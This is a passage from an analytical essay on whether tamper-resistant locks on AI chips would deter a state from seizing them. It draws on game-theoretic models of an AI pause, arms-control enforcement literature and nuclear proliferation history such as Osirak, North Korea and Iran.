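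However, private testing has a drawback, because a state that owns or can obtain the chips may learn more about the lock than published tests reveal. Suppose it finds out in advance whether the delay would be three months or 21, and seizes the chips only if it would be three. Other governments, who expected 12 months on average, would then have only three whenever a seizure happened. A seizure is therefore a sign that the lock may be weaker than the tests suggested.

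Other governments' doubts matter as well. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states may stop trusting each other's compliance because they think chip monitoring is likely to be subverted, whether or not anyone has managed it. They could instead switch the chips off and let rivals inspect them, but they would lose the economic benefit of running them.

### If the cryptography failed

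A state might also hope to avoid working on each chip individually. If it could forge the keyholders' signatures, it could license all the seized chips itself, however many there were. In the formula for the delay, $c$ would become so large that only $S$ would remain.

A government with strong AI models might use them to look for a weakness that would let it open the lock almost immediately after a seizure. Suppose it thought they had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. In the running example, a 16 per cent chance was enough to make seizure worthwhile, so the government could go ahead even if it thought its models would probably fail.

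If AI systems broke some other signature scheme, that would be only weak evidence that they could open a compute lock, because signature schemes can depend on different mathematical problems and a weakness in one need not carry over to another. The main design in Petrie's paper uses ECDSA, a signature scheme that Petrie describes as extensively used and validated. A flaw in the cryptography also would not help a state against blocks that don't use cryptography.

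Designers can use the same AI systems to look for weaknesses before they build anything. Mixing several kinds of block on each chip would also limit the damage from any one weakness. If four kinds were equally common, a break in one would open a quarter of the blocks, but the attacker needs more than half. Petrie wants some of the blocks to resist quantum computers, which might break the public-key schemes in common use, but notes that the quantum-resistant schemes are still under review.

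Replacing a broken scheme is much harder once it is in a chip. Nobody can update a lock whose public keys are wired into the circuits, and Ansari similarly says that security hardware in general has to be replaced when its cryptographic method becomes obsolete. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would displace the others in frontier AI between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. A government considering a seizure in the 2030s would therefore be asking whether its newest AI models could break cryptography that the designers had chosen years before.

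## Whether others would use the time, and whether the state expects them to

A lock that holds for a year gives other governments a year to act, but this deters a state only if it believes they will. Arms-control experts have long had doubts about whether governments would act. In January 1961, when the debate about a nuclear test ban was mostly about detecting secret tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the experts were neglecting what would happen after a country was caught cheating.

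He had made the core of the argument a year earlier in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960). The risk of detection does not deter a violator that expects to gain more by cheating than it will lose when others find out. The 1961 article adds that a violator may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. A state that seized governed chips could discourage a reaction by threatening war, circumvent sanctions by trading through friendly countries, or absorb them by stockpiling supplies beforehand.

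For AI agreements, the question is still largely open. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 2026 survey of proposed agreements goes no further than detection. They do not specify what response should follow a violation, or what it would need to deter one.

### Why governments let violations pass

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out why Iklé expected governments to do too little in response to violations. He thought world opinion would not trouble a violator for long, because people forget. The injured government might care more about its long-term plans than about reversing something already done. International organisations could help keep up pressure, but a violator could exploit their weaknesses. Economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and Iklé doubted they would work without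 military measures behind them.

Iklé divided the military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming the weapons work it had given up. These deter weakly, because a cheat gains if nobody notices and is no worse off than before the agreement if somebody does. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures, such as a lasting military build-up, leave the violator worse off than before. They deter better, but the injured country has to pay for them and live with a more dangerous rivalry, which he called a "double sacrifice".

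An open seizure would remove one common excuse for doing nothing, because governments could not dispute for long that soldiers were in a data centre. Brad Roberts notes that American allies often disputed American evidence of cheating, and that some probably found it easier to argue about the evidence than to act on it. Governments could still disagree about how much a seizure mattered to them, and Roberts finds that states seldom join in enforcement when the cheating does not threaten them.

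*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) studies four cases in which other governments detected a violation: Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. The radar is the closest to an open seizure. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, American officials thought an illegal early-warning radar very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly see it. The Soviet Union built one anyway. According to Koch and colleagues, its leaders expected detection and assumed they could tolerate the American response.

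The United States demanded for more than six years that the radar come down, and the Soviet Union eventually gave way, although Koch and colleagues think it might have held out longer if Mikhail Gorbachev had not come to power. The firm response reversed the violation but had not deterred it, because Soviet leaders had not expected such a response.

In the other three cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. Germany wanted to restore its national greatness, while by 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing the treaty. Koch and colleagues suggest that this difference in stakes may matter more than anything else. They concede that their sample is skewed, since every case is a violation. It therefore offers little evidence of how often fear of a response has kept a government from cheating.

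### A price for deterrence

Gan's November 2026 model of an AI pause calculates how much detection is needed to deter a country from breaking the agreement when the response is worth carrying out. In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower, have agreed to stop improving their most capable AI systems, and each decides whether to keep the agreement or secretly continue. The model covers secret advances, not open seizures, and Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, without evidence for their size.

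| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These payoffs assume that surviving is worth 1 to each country and that control over the future is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one of them advances alone and takes it all. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Mutual restraint is therefore worth $0.9 \times (1 + 2) - 0.2 = 2.5$ to each country, and a race is worth $0.6 \times (1 + 2) - 0.8 = 1.0$.

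Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0. Monitoring can change this, but only if the country that learns of a secret advance would really respond. In the model the response is to restart its own programme. By then the agreement has failed, and the country has to choose between a dangerous race and waiting while its rival wins. Racing is better if

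$$(1-p_2)\,\chi Z > (c-d) + (p_2-p_1)\,Y.$$

The left side is the control the country can still win, which is its share $\chi$ of the prize $Z$ multiplied by the chance $1-p_2$ of surviving a race. The right side is the extra cost of developing AI instead of pausing, $c-d$, plus the extra risk to the country's survival value $Y$ when two countries advance instead of one. In the example, the left side is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ and the right side is $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$, so the country gains by restarting and the threat is credible.

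The margin depends on how dangerous a race is. Gan also runs the calculation with the risks from the Plan A scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. With the other values unchanged, the left side falls to 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost alone. The leader would rather let its rival go ahead than race it, so no amount of monitoring deters the rival. In Gan's calculation, the threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable. The threat is therefore least believable to people who think a race would probably kill everyone, although they also have the most reason to want an agreement.

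Now suppose the threat is credible. Write $\mathcal{C}$ for the value of mutual restraint (2.5), $\mathcal{T}$ for a successful secret advance (3.2) and $\mathcal{R}$ for a race (1.0). Monitors who would discover a secret advance at an average rate of $m$ a month have a chance of $1-e^{-mw}$ of doing so within the response window $w$. The cheat ends up in a race if they do and gets the whole prize if they don't, so it complies when

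$$\mathcal{C} \ge (1-e^{-mw})\,\mathcal{R} + e^{-mw}\,\mathcal{T}.$$

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters:

$$m \ge \frac{\xi}{w}, \qquad \xi = \ln\frac{\mathcal{T}-\mathcal{R}}{\mathcal{C}-\mathcal{R}}.$$

The quantity $\xi$ measures the temptation to cheat by comparing what a cheat gains by escaping discovery, $3.2 - 1.0 = 2.2$, with what a country loses when restraint ends and a race begins, $2.5 - 1.0 = 1.5$. In the example, $\xi$ is 0.383. With a window of 12 months, $m$ has to be about 0.032, so monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret advance.

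That is slow, and it gives them only a 32 per cent chance of discovering the advance in time. It is still just enough to deter a calculating government, which has little to gain from cheating over the 2.5 it already gets and a lot to lose. But a government that has miscalculated or no longer cares may cheat anyway, and at that level of monitoring it would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

More monitoring would narrow the gap, but its cost limits how much countries will accept. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at level $m$ at $27m$ for each country. Since an agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept an $m$ above $1.5/27$, or about 0.056. At that maximum, a secret advance with a 12-month window would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take more than three times as much monitoring.

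### A window that shrinks

The same limit on spending also sets the shortest workable window. If $m$ cannot exceed 0.056, then $w$ must be at least $0.383/0.056$, or 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

The window starts at 12 months because that is how long the follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower is six months behind, but most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with computing power doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later would close the same gap in capability in less time.

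| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window passes 6.9 months at month 18.9, assuming the leader restarts as soon as it learns of the violation. If it takes a month to restart, the agreement lasts only to month 14.8. If it takes two months, the agreement lasts only to month 10.9, eight months less than with an immediate restart.

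The dates depend on the model's inputs. Gan assumes that the leader's window is 12 months, and between countries with equal computing power the follower's window would start at 4.4 months, too short for an agreement on these terms. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, but in the same calibration, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while its rival cheated would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts. Even where restraint is a possible outcome, so is mutual cheating, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too.

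### When everyone knows at once

Soldiers in a data centre can be discovered without an inspectorate, so the cost of monitoring hardly matters in an open seizure, and neither does the 6.9-month limit that Gan derives from that cost. The window also does not shrink in quite the same way, because the lock sets most of its length and adding chips elsewhere does not make a lock easier to break.

The same deterrence calculation applies to an open seizure, but the unknown is the response rather than detection. A secret advance fails if others detect it in time and then respond effectively, so its chance of failure is the product of those two probabilities. With Gan's payoffs, that product must reach 32 per cent to deter a state. If inspectors have an even chance of detecting the advance, an effective response must be 64 per cent likely once they do. If a state seizes chips openly, detection is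 certain, and a 32 per cent chance of an effective response is enough. Deterrence then depends entirely on that response, because the state has already accepted that everyone will know.

The 32 per cent figure depends on the agreement, because the more members gain from complying, the weaker the threat needed to hold them to it. In the running example of the earlier sections, a state facing a 12-month delay holds back only if it sees at least a 54 per cent chance that others will stop it. The threshold is higher there because that state gets nothing from complying, whereas Gan's countries already enjoy most of what they could win by cheating.

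Delay also tempts other governments to put off responding, which Gan's model leaves out. In that model, the choice is to restart or to keep waiting until the rival has won. Governments facing a state that has seized locked chips can postpone the decision because nothing terrible will happen this month. Each postponement may look sensible, but together they can use up the time the delay provides. So it matters which responses governments would still find worth carrying out after a seizure.

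### Withheld approvals and chips

Refusing to sign licences is the easiest response, because the keyholders need only do nothing. Inaction therefore favours the enforcers here, whereas Iklé worried about governments that could not bring themselves to act. A keyholder also loses little by refusing, unless the seizing state can threaten it or has something it wants.

A keyholder's refusal loses value as the seizing state's engineers progress, though. Refusing denies the state a year's use of the chips when the engineers have a year's work left, but only a month's use when they have a month left. By then, the keyholder might prefer to exchange its signature for the release of detained staff or a trade deal. The state would therefore have a strong reason to exaggerate how close its engineers were to finishing.

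Withheld approvals also cause the delay itself. A state that expects to wait 12 months has already counted them in that estimate, so they can't be counted again as something it fears during the wait.

A halt in chip deliveries is a separate loss. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments could therefore cut off a state's supply on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could block these supplies for months or years.

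Suppliers would probably carry out this threat to halt deliveries. They would lose few sales as long as other customers want the chips, and delivering more hardware to a government that has just seized some would be reckless. The threat should matter most to a host state that has no chip industry. A state has less to fear if it makes its own chips or thinks it will never need more than those it has seized. In any case, halting deliveries would not stop the state from using the seized chips once they run.

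### Sanctions

Wider sanctions reduce the trade of the governments that impose them, and do not by themselves bring the chips back. Iklé's reasons for inaction all apply here. After a few years the injured governments may want normal relations again, as several members of the UN Security Council did with Iraq. A seizing state that expects this will plan to hold out until then.

While the lock keeps the chips idle, the state has gained nothing from them. Other governments can offer to lift sanctions if it returns the chips, which gives them a reason to impose sanctions beyond anger or setting an example. Once the chips are running, the state would have to give up something it is already using, and those who want to restore trade can argue that the damage is done. Sanctions are therefore most worth imposing early, before anyone knows how long the lock will hold. There is a long record of sanctions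 against states seeking nuclear weapons, but how well they worked is a separate question.

A government that announces sanctions on the first day also gives up less than one that threatens force, which makes the announcement easier to believe but less frightening. By Iklé's reasoning, it would work best on the cautious states that a lock already deters most.

### Resuming development

If a state breaks an agreement to restrain AI, its rivals can drop their own restraint. This is what Iklé called a restorative measure, and he objected that a cheat loses nothing if the only result is a return to the old rivalry. But the cheat does lose if it was better off under the agreement. In Gan's payoffs, a country falls from 2.5 to 1.0 when restraint gives way to a race, because the race is costly and may end in catastrophe. The threat of a renewed race therefore deters a government that values the agreement,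 but not one that signed reluctantly and expects to win.

A lock should make rivals more willing to resume racing. In an ordinary breakout, the cheating state has already started, but a state that seizes locked chips may have to wait months to use them while its rivals run theirs. Suppose this head start raises the rivals' share of control in Gan's model from a half to three quarters. The left side of the credibility condition then rises from 1.2 to 1.8, while the right side stays at 0.8. The race is now worth only 0.4 to the seizing state, so a 25 per cent chance of facing one is enough to deter it.

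This works only if the rivals can run their own chips. If the seizing state holds one of the keys to those chips, the rivals must be able to reach a quorum without it. The risk of catastrophe matters too. A government that believes an unrestrained race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster would be foolish to start one over chips that nobody can use yet, rather than stop the seizing state some other way.

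### Sabotage and attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on sabotage. They argue that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain permanent dominance, and that each would sabotage the other's project before it succeeded. The methods range from covertly corrupting a system's training to bombing data centres. If every state expects this, they argue, none will try to gain such dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

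Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the analogy with nuclear deterrence. They argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly requires a rival to act immediately. Projects may also be hard to see, and sabotage may fail or the victim may rebuild elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the clearest threshold is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people, and that deterrence can work without exact thresholds.

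An open seizure settles much of this dispute in favour of MAIM, because the line crossed is clear and others know where the building is and which government is responsible. Timing also becomes less of a problem. David Abecassis objected that self-improving AI systems might outpace any response within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. A lock that holds for months would give others some time even if Abecassis is right.

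The lock does rule out the gentlest form of sabotage, corrupting a training run, because the chips are not running. During the wait, the remaining targets are the chips themselves, their power supply and cooling, and the laboratory where engineers are working on the lock. All but the laboratory are large and hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the biggest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily.

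The remaining objection, which Wildeford and Delaney call the biggest problem, is that the victim of an attack can threaten to retaliate, and the threat may deter the attacker. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering whether to disable an American data centre might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

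Even a small risk of war can deter another government from striking to stop the seizure. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping the seizure is worth 100 to that government, a war is worth $-2{,}000$, and a strike has a 60 per cent chance of working. If the strike carries a 1 per cent risk of war, it is worth $60 - 20 = 40$, and the government should order it. At a 5 per cent risk, it is worth $-40$. The seizing state therefore only needs to convince others that the risk is above 3 per cent, which is probably possible for a nuclear power but not for a small host state.

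Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or others destroy it, so it may as well try. This is a strong objection to MAIM as a general strategy but a weaker one for governed compute, because a state that complies keeps its data centres and can use them for permitted work. If it seizes the chips and someone bombs the data centre, it loses that permitted use too. An agreement that left its members with only idle chips would not have this advantage.

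Hendrycks and Khoja recommend starting with small steps and escalating if the state carries on. A long delay suits that approach, since other governments can cut the power in the second month and hold off bombing until the tenth. But they will not know when the state will get the chips running. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, and fear of this may lead it to strike while a negotiated return is still possible.

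Two of Rehman's co-authors have looked for responses that do not require attacking anyone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. After a seizure, a threatened government would need little persuasion to strengthen its own defences, because it would benefit from them whatever others did. A year's delay would give it time to do so. The more those defences limited what the seizing state could do with working chips, the less reason that state would have had to take them.

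### What the seizing state would expect

The prospect of others responding deters a state only if the state believes they will. In the running example with a 12-month lock, the state seizes the compute if it thinks others act at a rate below about 6.5 per cent a month. If the true rate is 10 per cent, it has underestimated them, as the Soviet Union did over the radar, and they stop it 70 per cent of the time. If the true rate is zero but the state believes it is 10 per cent, the state is deterred and nobody learns that the threat was empty.

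Koch and colleagues advise governments to work out likely violations and their own responses before an agreement takes effect. They admit that publishing these plans is awkward, because it makes a government seem to expect its partner to cheat, but they think potential violators need to hear the message. Hendrycks and Khoja see more use in ambiguity. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks without saying exactly which attacks would prompt one, and that nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that ambiguity deters attacks, because it is not clear that anyone able to take down the grid has wanted to.

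A vague threat seems a poor way to deter a state from seizing chips, because seizure is easy to define in advance and a state that badly wants the computing power will read any vagueness in its own favour. Governments could promise the easier responses in detail, including the date chip deliveries would stop and the terms for resuming them, and leave military action unspecified.

The number of parties also affects what a state can expect. Krasnoyarsk was the only purely bilateral case that Koch and colleagues studied, and the only case they count as a success. They doubt that America's allies, who thought the violation less serious, would have kept up the demand for six years if they had been parties to the treaty. But a larger group weakens some responses and strengthens others. If each keyholder in the earlier five-of-seven example is a government with an independent 80 per cent chance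 of standing firm after a seizure, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least three refuse to sign, which keeps the chips locked. If sanctions need all seven to agree, the chance of getting them is 21 per cent.

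## What states did when the open route to nuclear weapons was slow and visible

No state has yet faced a compute lock, but many have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. A government that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wants a bomb can divert material that IAEA inspectors monitor, or leave the treaty, but either way others will probably know before the weapon is ready. It can also build in secret, or stop short of a bomb. The historical record shows which of these options governments chose and how they fared, but it contains much less evidence about governments that never tried.

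### Sprinting, sheltering, hiding and hedging

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, argued that researchers had concentrated on why states want nuclear weapons and neglected how they get them. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) argues that a state's choice of method affects its chance of success, and his book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) applies the idea to every known case. According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, at least 29 states have made some effort to acquire nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build a bomb, and ten succeeded. Narang sorts the states' efforts into four strategies.

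| Strategy | What the state does | Examples | States that built a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | Builds as fast as it can, because nobody is able to stop it | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | 6 of 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit | Builds while a great power protects it or looks away | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | 3 of 3 |
| Hiding | Builds in secret | South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria | 1 of 10 |
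| Hedging | Stops short of a bomb but keeps the option | Japan, Germany, Sweden, Brazil | None while hedging |

Switzer's review *Seeking The Bomb* (2024) counts ten hiders. Of these, only South Africa succeeded. American officials suspected the country but had little concrete information. South Africa announced its weapons in 1993, after dismantling them.

Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, explains how states choose a strategy in Narang's theory. A state hedges if it faces no acute threat, has a great power's formal promise of protection, or has politicians who can't agree on wanting a bomb. Otherwise, it sprints if nobody can stop it, shelters behind a great power if one needs it for some other purpose, and hides if it has neither advantage.

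This supports the pessimists about deterrence. Once a vulnerable government had firmly decided it wanted a bomb, the prospect of exposure usually led it to switch routes rather than give up. But nine of the ten states that tried in secret failed, so the covert route was a poor substitute for the open one.

The covert AI programme in the earlier example had a prize of 30, a loss of 40 if caught and a cost of 5. With a 90 per cent chance of being caught, it would be worth −38, and a government that knew the odds would comply. The ten hiders could not have known their odds. They also sought the whole prize, unlike a state that can hide only a fraction of the chips it might seize. Some of them may also have had little fear of being caught. Narang says such leaders often calculate that "they'll lose the program but not the regime". Israel bombed Syria's hidden reactor in 2007, within weeks of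 its completion by Narang's account, and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for another 17 years. If the prize is 100 and a state has nothing to lose beyond the cost of the programme, hiding is worth 5 even with a 90 per cent chance of being caught.

North Korea changed routes to a bomb when an agreement blocked one of them. Under its 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, it stopped using its reactor at Yongbyon to make plutonium for weapons, and inspectors could verify this. Shaw notes that it pursued a bomb through uranium while the framework was in force, and that the United States was late in keeping its own commitments. After the framework collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than three years' warning of this open breakout and did not stop it. Narang thinks North Korea could not have succeeded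 without China's protection.

A state can also hedge, an option missing from the earlier comparison of open seizure, secret preparation and hidden chips. A hedger keeps the rules but uses permitted work to shorten the time it would need if it ever broke them. Japan's civilian nuclear industry has this effect, and a Japanese defence minister called it a "latent deterrent". A state subject to a compute lock could hedge by training engineers on sample chips that the agreement let it test. If this cut its expected delay from 12 months to six, the value of seizure to the state in the running example would rise from −17 to 18 before the state had broken any rule. Supervised tests meant to convince governments that a lock is strong would also give their engineers practice.

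Narang's model assigns more than 85 per cent of the historical cases to the right strategy. Switzer regards it as a heuristic, not a testable statistical model, partly because it starts with states that already want a bomb for fear of their neighbours and then sorts them by whether they face a threat. Hindsight may also bias the success rates, because it is easier to recognise that a great power sheltered a programme after the programme has survived. Shaw raises the most serious limitation for the study of deterrence, which is that Narang studied only states that had explored nuclear weapons, so the theory does not cover the majority that never did. The table therefore omits any states that exposure deterred from exploring them.

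### The states that never started

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) combined a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way, but the threat of sanctions had deterred states from starting them.

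Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so over the following three decades or so, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. Sanctions look far less effective when judged by the cases in which they were imposed. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), counts three successes in 22 cases, or about 14 per cent.

Miller explains both figures by selection. In the mid-1970s Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish states that took certain steps towards a bomb. From then on, governments that relied on American trade, aid or troops had good reason to expect to lose them if they pursued a bomb, so they didn't. The governments that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose, so sanctions failed to stop them.

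In a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann compared the problem to judging a speed limit. A count of speeding tickets leaves out the drivers who slowed down because they expected a fine.

The error could be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 governments would seek a bomb if nobody threatened them with sanctions. The threat stops 20 from starting, and imposed sanctions make one of the other ten give up. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy prevented or ended 21 of the 30 programmes. But the visible record would be the same if only ten governments had ever wanted a bomb and the threat had deterred nobody.

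To tell these two worlds apart, a researcher needs a group that the threat should have affected less. Let $D$ be the share of states dependent on the United States that start a programme in a given year, and $I$ the share among more independent states. The effect of the threat is then roughly

$$(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}) - (I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}).$$

If $D$ fell from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent and $I$ from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the threat would account for a fall of 1.3 percentage points. Anything that discouraged all states equally would cancel out in the comparison. Miller's statistical models use a more elaborate version of it, with 1976 as the dividing year.

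Several contributors to the roundtable thought the effect might partly have other causes. Fuhrmann pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, too close to the American laws for statistics to separate their effects cleanly. Julia Macdonald said much the same of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries set up in the mid-1970s to restrict sales of nuclear technology. Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone had not been enough. He also asked why export controls would hold back only America's friends. No country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, while several others have.

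That reply is persuasive on the timing, but it leaves the governments' motives uncertain. Macdonald noted that Miller mostly infers what they believed from what they did. Taiwan might have taken American threats seriously and carried on anyway because it feared abandonment or thought it could keep its work hidden. Miller agreed the book needed more evidence from inside these governments and said few of the documents were open.

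Jayita Sarkar objected that American policy was too inconsistent to count as a credible threat. Washington waived or ignored its rules for India, and then for Pakistan once it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Miller accepts the exceptions but argues that policy still became much stricter than before 1964. The exceptions fit Narang's account of shelter, and suggest that a state useful to the main enforcers could expect to be forgiven for seizing chips.

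The cases of South Korea and Taiwan also avoid the selection problem. Both states began their programmes before the American threat became credible, so it had not kept them from starting, and both stopped under American pressure. Miller argues that sanctions can work on a running programme if the government depends on the country imposing them and had underestimated the risk. They may also work if they turn out heavier than the government expected, which is how he explains why Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down.

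These results are the opposite of De Bruin's findings on coups, where rival forces made attempts fail without making them rarer. Sanctions seem to have made attempts rarer but done little to stop those already under way. The difference makes sense because armed rivals physically stop plotters, whereas a determined government can accept the harm from sanctions and continue. Miller's study is therefore good evidence that a credible threat of loss deters dependent states. It is weaker evidence that a lock would deter them, because those states held back for fear of losing American support, and delay mattered only insofar as it gave the United States time to withdraw that support.

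Andrew Coe, another contributor, argues that rewards should work as well as sanctions if they are equally credible. He thinks offers to France and Pakistan failed because both expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped. A promise of licensed computing power would have the same weakness if a state expected to keep the computing power after breaking the rules.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues that a civilian energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and makes sanctions more costly. This is an encouraging precedent for letting states run governed chips under licence instead of leaving them idle, although permitted use also allows a state to hedge.

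### Iraq after Osirak

Iraq is the best-known case of a state that continued its nuclear programme in secret after others attacked its open one. In the late 1970s France was building it a research reactor near Baghdad, which the French called Osirak. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its nuclear sites were subject to IAEA inspection. Israel believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Sabotage in France and an Iranian air raid failed to stop the project. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

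For many years Western officials counted the raid as a success. Bill Clinton later called it "a really good thing". But Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists from the programme, and concluded that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before.

Iraq's earlier effort was "directionless and disorganized", according to an article by Braut-Hegghammer that Fields quotes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best", according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The reactor was also poorly suited to making a bomb. To get plutonium out of it, Iraq would have had to shut it down and remove fuel rods without inspectors noticing, and France had promised to close the reactor if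 it detected any military use.

However, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq intended to learn from Osirak what it would need to know if it later acquired an uninspected reactor better suited to producing plutonium in quantity. In Narang's terms, this looks more like hedging than a purely civilian project.

After the raid Saddam Hussein secretly set up a formal weapons programme. His scientists chose uranium over plutonium and worked on several ways of enriching it at once, in case some failed. Saddam agreed to a tenfold increase in staff and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Progress was fitful until 1987, and the war with Iran drained the country's resources, but by 1991 Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb. Then the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and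 UN inspectors found and dismantled the programme. Fields thinks Iraq could otherwise have had nuclear weapons by the middle or late 1990s.

So the attack seems to have turned an open, hesitant programme into a covert and determined one. It is harder to say how much of the determination came from the attack, because Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and eight years of fighting might have persuaded Saddam to seek a bomb anyway. Braut-Hegghammer also credits the raid with forcing Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The raid therefore made an attempt more likely but slowed it down. The delay mattered a great deal because Saddam invaded Kuwait before the bomb was ready, which the raid's planners could not have counted on in 1981.

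The case shows what happens when others attack a state that has not yet broken out, so it does not directly test expected delay. For governed compute, it is mostly a warning about how others respond. If they might bomb a data centre that is running under licence, complying with the agreement no longer protects it, and the state may as well hide its compute elsewhere. That risk lowers the value of complying in the earlier formula, so the lock would have to hold for longer to deter the state.

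Braut-Hegghammer does not think every attack has this effect. The Belfer Center brief suggests that a country with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too costly and give up, while one that already knows how to produce material for a weapon can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want one. For countries between these two, an attack could have either result. The brief's example of an advanced state was Iran, which could enrich uranium in 2011 but whose leaders did not seem to have agreed to build a bomb.

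### Iran's hidden and open programmes

Iran has tried nearly every route in turn. In August 2002, according to a Hudson Institute paper, news surfaced that it was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

Exposure worked at first, and Iran agreed under pressure in late 2003 to suspend enrichment and accept more intrusive inspections. It resumed enrichment after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president in 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. Iran expanded Natanz in view of inspectors while building a second secret plant underground at Fordow, which became public in 2009, according to Wikipedia's *History of the nuclear program of Iran*.

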